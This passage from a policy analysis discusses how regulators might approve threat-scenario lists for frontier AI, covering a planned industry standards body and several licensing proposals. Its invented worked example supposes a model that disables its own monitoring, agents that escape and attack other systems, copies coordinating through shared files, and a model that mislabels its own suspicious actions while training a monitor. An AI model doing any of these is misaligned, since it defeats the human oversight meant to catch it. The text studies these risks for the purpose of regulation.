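OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also planning a shared standards body. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on one, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the body is provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) and that the companies hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

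Stan (2026) explains in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the model for SAFA is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American brokers. FINRA has powers that the plan for SAFA lacks. The law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises its work. SAFA would begin without government oversight. The companies had wanted federal involvement, but the White House told them to agree within the industry first.

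SAFA would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, define what auditors need to know, and explain how voluntary safety promises should work in practice. Its planners disagree about whether SAFA should also test models itself, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*. Some think that CAISI, the government's testing centre, lacks the resources to test models thoroughly.

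The reported plans do not include approving a developer's threat scenarios, but SAFA could improve the lists by collecting incidents from every member. If one company's agents attacked an outside system in April, the others could add the scenario and check their own tests before July. A common minimum list would also make it harder for one developer to gain time by ignoring a danger its rivals were testing for.

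The companies might agree on the scenarios they already find easy to test. The dispute over the design basis threat showed that even a public agency finds it hard to separate judgements about danger from judgements about cost. SAFA's founders would pay for the safeguards its standards required, and developers outside the group could ignore those standards.

OpenAI has since proposed a broader rule for the industry. On 30 November Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested limiting how far AI may surpass human abilities and having developers show that their safeguards are sufficient before they build more powerful systems. The first threshold would depend on whether a developer can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). To set common benchmarks, OpenAI proposes combining other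 tests with perplexity, a score that falls as a model gets better at predicting the next piece of text.

Perplexity is easy to compare across models, so companies could use it to decide when to stop and review their safeguards, but not which threats to review. Two models with the same perplexity could pose very different risks if one worked alone in a sealed environment and the other ran as a thousand agents with internet access.

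## Proposals for advance approval of AI scenarios, and the arguments

Four proposals published between 2024 and 2026 would give regulators more control over frontier AI than most current laws and bills do. Some would require permission to train a model, and others would require permission to use or release it. None would have the regulator approve a developer's scenario list as a separate step, though one comes close.

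### Certification on the model of aircraft

*Certified Safe* (2024) adapts the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) process for certifying new types of aircraft. A developer would need the agreement of a hypothetical federal AI agency to pass each of a series of gates. The process would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold that California later adopted.

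Before training, the developer would apply for authorisation. In the application, it would describe the model, the training schedule, the safety measures and the security of the data centres. It would also predict the model's test scores at several points during training, giving a range for each. A board of officials and independent experts would check the reasoning.

Suppose the developer predicts that the half-trained model will solve 20% to 30% of a set of hacking exercises, but it solves 45%. The developer would have to revise its later predictions and might have to strengthen its safeguards. The board could stop the training if it probably would not have authorised the run given the revised predictions.

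During training, the agency and the developer would settle the "certification basis", the list of requirements that the finished model must meet. The agency would be mainly responsible for this list, and the developer for a plan of tests to show that the model meets each requirement. The FAA builds its lists from standard rules and adds "special conditions" for an aircraft's unusual features. The Airbus A380 had 32. Similarly, if evaluators found that a model in training could browse the internet by itself, the agency could require it to obey the instructions that websites give to automated visitors.

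This is the closest of the four proposals to pre-approval. The agency would settle the list before the developer ran its final tests, and agreeing to the list would imply that a model meeting every item was ready for release. But the items are requirements, not threat scenarios, and the agency would mostly write them itself. Officials consider scenarios earlier, when they decide which requirements to set. The FAA, for example, requires a way for a flight attendant to enter the cockpit in an emergency, because the pilots might become incapacitated.

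*Certified Safe* calls the difficulty of listing threat scenarios "perhaps the most threatening of all challenges" to approving AI before release. People have little experience of the technology, so they may recognise some harms only after they occur. Regulators may also assume that no future harm will be much worse than past ones. Threats can also combine. Ten scenarios make 45 pairs and twenty make 190, and a model can pass a test for every scenario without being tested on any pair. The proposal would also search for threats through public comment, consultation with other agencies and commissioned studies, but it treats the problem as unsolved.

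### Permission for training runs

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes introducing approval in stages. Companies would first notify the government of planned frontier training runs. Later they might have to submit a structured argument that the run itself was acceptably safe, covering the capabilities they expected, their security measures and their testing plans. In time a regulator might have to approve each run, as regulators already do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. It might also decide whether a company could release the finished model.

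If a company refused to take part, governments could enforce this by denying it the large clusters of advanced chips that frontier training needs. Belfield acknowledges that this would work only while training still required so many chips.

The regulator would approve the run as a whole. It could refuse because the company had overlooked a scenario, but it would not rule on each scenario separately. A company whose application failed for several reasons might therefore not learn whether its list of scenarios was good enough.

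### Audited estimates of risk

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, would have the regulator look mainly at the size of the risk. They define risk modelling as tracing the steps from each source of danger to the harm, then estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be. In one arrangement they describe, the law would require developers to do this work, and independent experts would audit it. The regulator would compare the result with a preset limit before certifying the model for deployment. The paper leaves policymakers to choose the limit and assign responsibilities.

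Suppose the limit is a 10 in 100,000 chance per year of an event that kills more than 1,000 people. A developer models six scenarios with a combined probability of 6 in 100,000, so the model passes. An auditor then finds a seventh scenario with a probability of 5 in 100,000, which raises the total to 11 in 100,000, and the model fails. In this arrangement, a missing scenario makes the model look safer, and the auditor is the main check on the developer's list of scenarios.

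Touzet and colleagues doubt that a fixed list of accidents, like the one for American reactors, could work for AI. People can use a general-purpose model in countless settings, and it may develop unexpected abilities or find ways around a safety rule. Nobody can directly test for some catastrophes, such as loss of control. They also found that every safety-critical industry they studied demands firm guarantees against some events, and they want the same for the most severe AI risks. They therefore call for research into AI systems that developers can prove are safe. Until such systems exist, a regulator following this approach would have to rely on audits and uncertain estimates.

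### Resident examiners

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, published a plan for federal regulation in August 2026. It illustrated the plan in *The Frontier Scenario* (2026), a fictional account of a company called Unicorn AI.

Unicorn files a safety framework covering five areas: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, automated AI research, manipulation and autonomy. For each area it explains how it tests for the risk, why those tests are good enough, and the capability level at which it will add safeguards. The regulator approves the framework against minimum standards and publishes it. Ten to twelve federal examiners then work at the company permanently, like the Federal Reserve supervisors at the largest banks. They can read test results and see who raised a concern with whom, so they might notice a scenario that staff had suggested and managers had dropped.

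Training does not need a licence. Unicorn must give 45 days' notice before it uses a new model internally, and a separate federal team gets 30 days to test a version without safeguards. The team gets further with cyberattacks than Unicorn's own testers did, which puts the model over one of the company's thresholds. Unicorn has to follow its own framework and stop internal use while it adds safeguards. The regulator later requires every developer to meet a minimum method for such tests and gives them 60 days to revise their frameworks.

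The regulator therefore approves areas of risk and methods of testing for a whole company, not the scenarios for a particular model. It has an emergency power to deal with dangers the standards do not cover, but only when the harm is imminent and severe. For a slower danger, it might have to wait for new standards unless the examiners could persuade the company to act. The plan's supporters wrote the story as an illustration, so it is not evidence that real examiners would spot problems in time.

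| Proposal | What the regulator approves | When | Who chooses the scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Certified Safe* | The training plan, the requirements and the finished model | Before training, before the final tests and before release | Mainly the regulator, when it writes the requirements |
| Belfield | The training run, and possibly the release | Before each | The developer, in its risk assessment |
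| Touzet and colleagues | The estimated risk, against a set limit | Before deployment | The developer, with an outside audit |
| ARI | The company's safety framework | When the company comes under the law, and after changes to the standards | The developer, within the regulator's minimum standards |

### Fixed rules or safety cases

These proposals differ partly in how much they rely on fixed rules. Buhl and colleagues compare two ways for a regulator to check that a developer has managed its risks. The regulator can tell the developer which tests and safeguards to use, or it can leave that choice to the developer and assess the resulting safety case.

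Rules are usually public and short, so outsiders can check whether the regulator enforces them consistently. They also give developers more legal certainty, often at a lower cost. But rules go out of date, and developers gain nothing by exceeding them. The regulator must also work out which practices are adequate, with less information than the companies have. Safety cases leave that work to the developer and can accommodate new methods, but reviewing each one takes time and judgement.

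Rules and safety cases can both fail through gaming or industry influence. A company can look for a loophole in a rule, or submit a weak safety case and hope the reviewer accepts it. It can also lobby the people who write the rules, or become the main source of information for the people who review the cases.

Buhl and colleagues conclude that safety cases suit frontier AI better than rules do, because the technology changes quickly, experts are unsure which precautions work, and the few companies involved can afford the cost. They would still use rules for well-understood dangers. As frontier models become more capable, regulators could also turn good practice from earlier safety cases into rules for models at the older level of capability.

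Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) reach a similar view in *From Principles to Rules*. They recommend beginning mostly with broad principles and close supervision, then adding rules as knowledge improves. Their advice assumes that a regulator can judge a company's practices better than it can write detailed rules. They accept that a regime with more rules might be preferable if that assumption is wrong.

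An influential 2024 paper by Joshua Clymer and others suggested combining the two approaches by turning arguments from safety cases into hard standards. Feakins and colleagues object that a safety case has to change with the system and its use, so turning it into a fixed rule defeats its purpose. They also criticise having a separate safety case for the first stage of training, because decisions at one stage affect the others.

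Both criticisms would apply to a regulator that froze the scenario list or reviewed it without the rest of the safety case. A list that stayed open would fit better with the critics' recommendation of hazard logs, in which engineers track each danger and what they are doing about it. A regulator could accept the log as it stood before training and require the developer to keep adding to it.

They also ask who decides when a fault is serious enough to count as a hazard. A model that has learned the wrong goal may be harmless in one product and disastrous in another. If a safety case covers only catastrophes, the threshold could be billions of dollars in expected damage or a certain number of foreseeable deaths. A regulator would have to settle on a threshold before it could fairly reject a list of scenarios for leaving the fault out.

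### Reasons to approve the list in advance

The most obvious reason for advance approval is the developer's conflict of interest. Each extra scenario costs the developer money and may delay a release, while other people bear most of the harm from an omission. Suppose analysing and guarding against a scenario costs $20 million and removes a 1% chance of a $10 billion disaster. The expected benefit to society is $100 million. If the developer would pay only $1 billion of the damage, its own expected benefit is $10 million, so it saves money by leaving the scenario out.

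Regulators face such pressures too, as the dispute over the NRC's list of attackers showed. An outside auditor could also look for omitted scenarios without a regulator approving the list. But a developer can ignore an auditor who has no power over the release, and has the same financial reason to do so.

*Certified Safe* argues that developers have good reason to behave well towards a regulator, because they will soon need its approval for another model. This should make them careful to follow instructions, but it gives them less reason to mention a danger the regulator has not thought of, since doing so could delay approval.

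Approval could also make safety cases easier to compare. If one developer considers sabotage by its own model and another does not, the same conclusion of "no unacceptable risk" means different things. Bank regulators avoid this problem by testing banks against the same severe but plausible crises, as Touzet and colleagues describe. But a prescribed core of scenarios would make safety cases comparable without anyone approving the additional scenarios that each developer chose. A prescribed core could also lead the whole industry to miss the same threats, which is a reason to keep requiring developers to search for other scenarios.

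Governments know things that developers do not. An intelligence agency may have learned that a terrorist group is looking for help with a particular toxin. Federal testers like those in ARI's story, who examine the same kind of danger at every company, can also see patterns that no single company can. The government could share this knowledge without approving anyone's list, but a developer could then ignore the warning. The government's advantage is greatest for deliberate misuse, because intelligence agencies are unlikely to know more than a model's developers about how the model might deceive them.

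Early approval could also settle disputes while they are easier to resolve. A developer that first hears of a missing scenario after training may need months of new tests for a model that is otherwise ready to sell. An accepted list would partly answer Dean Ball's complaint about unknown requirements, because developers would at least know which dangers to address.

Developers and regulators know least about a model before it is trained. An early agreement that fully binds the regulator would give the developer certainty but leave the public exposed to any threats the agreed list missed. The agreement would be of little use, though, if the regulator could change it at will. A reasonable compromise would let the regulator reopen the list only when it has new evidence, but set a low standard for what counts as new evidence.

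### Reasons not to

Approval could move responsibility from the developer to the regulator. If an accident arose from a scenario missing from the list, the company would point out that officials had accepted the list, and those officials might defend their decision instead of correcting it. The law could say that acceptance is no defence, just as British offshore operators remain responsible after HSE accepts their safety cases. This would help settle who is legally responsible, but the developer's staff might still relax once the list was approved. The law could therefore also require the developer to keep searching for missing scenarios and to state in its own name that the list is complete.

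The regulator also knows less about the technology than the developer does, which was one reason Ball doubted government standards. Schuett and colleagues' partial reply is that judging a company's work should be easier than prescribing it. But noticing a missing scenario is harder than judging a test the developer has described. The developer could help by submitting the scenarios it rejected and its reasons. Officials could then question those reasons, though the list would not include dangers nobody had thought of.

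A third worry is that developers would work to the list. Schuett and colleagues warn that specific rules can encourage box-ticking, and *Certified Safe* warns that very specific requirements can create an illusion of safety. The regulator could make box-ticking riskier by keeping some of its tests private and by repeating a sample of the developer's experiments without saying which. If a developer had cut corners on three of 50 experiments and the regulator repeated ten at random, the chance of including at least one of the three would be

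1 − (40 × 39 × 38) / (50 × 49 × 48) ≈ 50%

This would discourage careless work on the listed scenarios, but only open-ended testing could reveal others.

Ball also objects to the delay, which is costly for developers. The regulator could reduce it by reviewing the list while the developer prepares the training run. *Certified Safe* proposes saving time in a similar way, by settling the requirements during training.

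A deadline would also help, but it can be too short. The American drug law of 1938 gave the Food and Drug Administration only 60 days to reject an unsafe drug. Congress raised this to 180 days in 1962, after thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly abroad. The law must also specify what happens if the regulator misses the deadline. If a missed deadline counts as approval, an understaffed agency will accept lists of scenarios that nobody has read, but if it counts as refusal, the agency can stop a company by doing nothing.

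No list of scenarios can cover everything that millions of users might do with a general-purpose model. That is a reason not to treat any list as proof of safety, but it is a weaker reason to keep officials from reading one early, because a finished safety case depends on a list whether or not a regulator approves the list. Approval does add a danger, since an official stamp can make an incomplete list more convincing.

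One answer is for the regulator to approve scenarios for one use of a model at a time. Buhl and colleagues suggest that developers of more capable models may have to write safety cases for particular applications instead of general release. A regulator might accept one list of scenarios for a coding tool that 50 vetted companies will use, but require a longer list before public release. The developer would earn less in the meantime, and the public would wait longer for any benefits.

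### A worked example

The procedure, company and figures in this example are invented. A developer plans to train a model that will first help its own engineers and later go on sale to the public. Under the law, training cannot start until the regulator accepts the scenario list. The developer will need a finished safety case before release, because acceptance of the list does not authorise it.

The regulator prescribes a core of five scenarios for every developer:

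- An amateur uses the model to make and release a known virus.
- A criminal group uses it to shut down a hospital network.
- Thieves copy the model's weights.
- Agents under test break out and attack another company.
- While working for its developer, the model disables the monitoring that should catch it.

The developer proposes eight scenarios, four from the core and four from its own analysis. The latter four are: a trained team makes a virus more contagious, a political group manipulates voters, the model writes the same security flaw into many customers' software, and an employee misuses the internal version. It asks to exclude the core scenario about monitoring because its previous model never interfered with monitoring in 2,000 test tasks. It also submits the scenarios it rejected, with its reasons.

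The regulator has 30 days to reply, and it refuses the exclusion. If the tasks are independent, finding no interference in 2,000 of them shows only that the rate is below about 0.15% (3 ÷ 2,000), with 95% confidence. The developer plans a million internal tasks a year, so its evidence is consistent with as many as 1,500 attempts a year. The new model may also behave differently from the old one.

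The regulator then adds two scenarios. The first comes from intelligence agencies, which have warned that a foreign government is using front companies to buy access to AI models for hacking. The developer's security-cleared staff learn the method but not the source. The second comes from a rival's incident report, which describes copies of a model coordinating through shared files. The developer objects that its agents cannot share files. The regulator keeps the scenario on the list but will accept a test of that claim in place of a full analysis.

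The list now has eleven entries: the eight proposed, the one restored and the two added. The regulator also asks the developer to examine one combination, in which thieves steal the weights, remove the safeguards and give the model to someone who wants to make a virus. It accepts the list on day 45, and training begins.

Halfway through training, engineers discover that the model has labelled some of its own suspicious actions as harmless. The developer has been using it to label examples for training a new monitor. The accepted list of threat scenarios covers a model that disables a monitor, but not one that corrupts the monitor's training.

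The developer must stop the affected work at once, report the discovery within two days and propose temporary protection. The regulator then has ten days to decide whether training can continue. If the whole run is idle for those twelve days, at $10 million a day, the pause costs $120 million. Managers therefore have a strong reason to call the discovery a variation on a listed scenario. To prevent this, the law treats a danger as new if the tests planned for the listed scenarios would not have detected it. Engineers can check that without deciding how serious the danger is.

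The regulator lets training resume on day 12 of the pause, provided that people label the examples. It adds the discovery as the twelfth scenario. It does not have to show that the addition is worth the cost, because its earlier acceptance was explicitly open to new evidence.

| Stage | What the developer must do | What the regulator must do |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Submit its proposed and rejected scenarios | Compare them with the core, give reasons for changes and accept or refuse the list |
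| When a new danger appears | Stop the affected work, report the danger and propose protection | Decide whether training may resume, and update the list |
| Before release | Submit a safety case for all twelve scenarios and argue that nothing important is missing | Accept or refuse the whole case |
| After release | Monitor the model, report harm and revise the case | Restrict the model if necessary, and warn other developers |

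When the developer submits its safety case, the regulator finds that the safeguards against attacks on hospitals fail too often. It refuses the case, even though it accepted the attack scenario months earlier and the developer tested for it properly. The developer improves the safeguards, and the regulator accepts the revised case.

Six months after release, the model causes harm in a way that none of the twelve scenarios covers. The developer must report it, protect its users and revise the case, and it cannot use the regulator's acceptance as a defence in court. The regulator must decide whether the model can stay on the market while the case is revised. It must also tell other developers what happened and consider adding the scenario to the core, since their models may have the same weakness.
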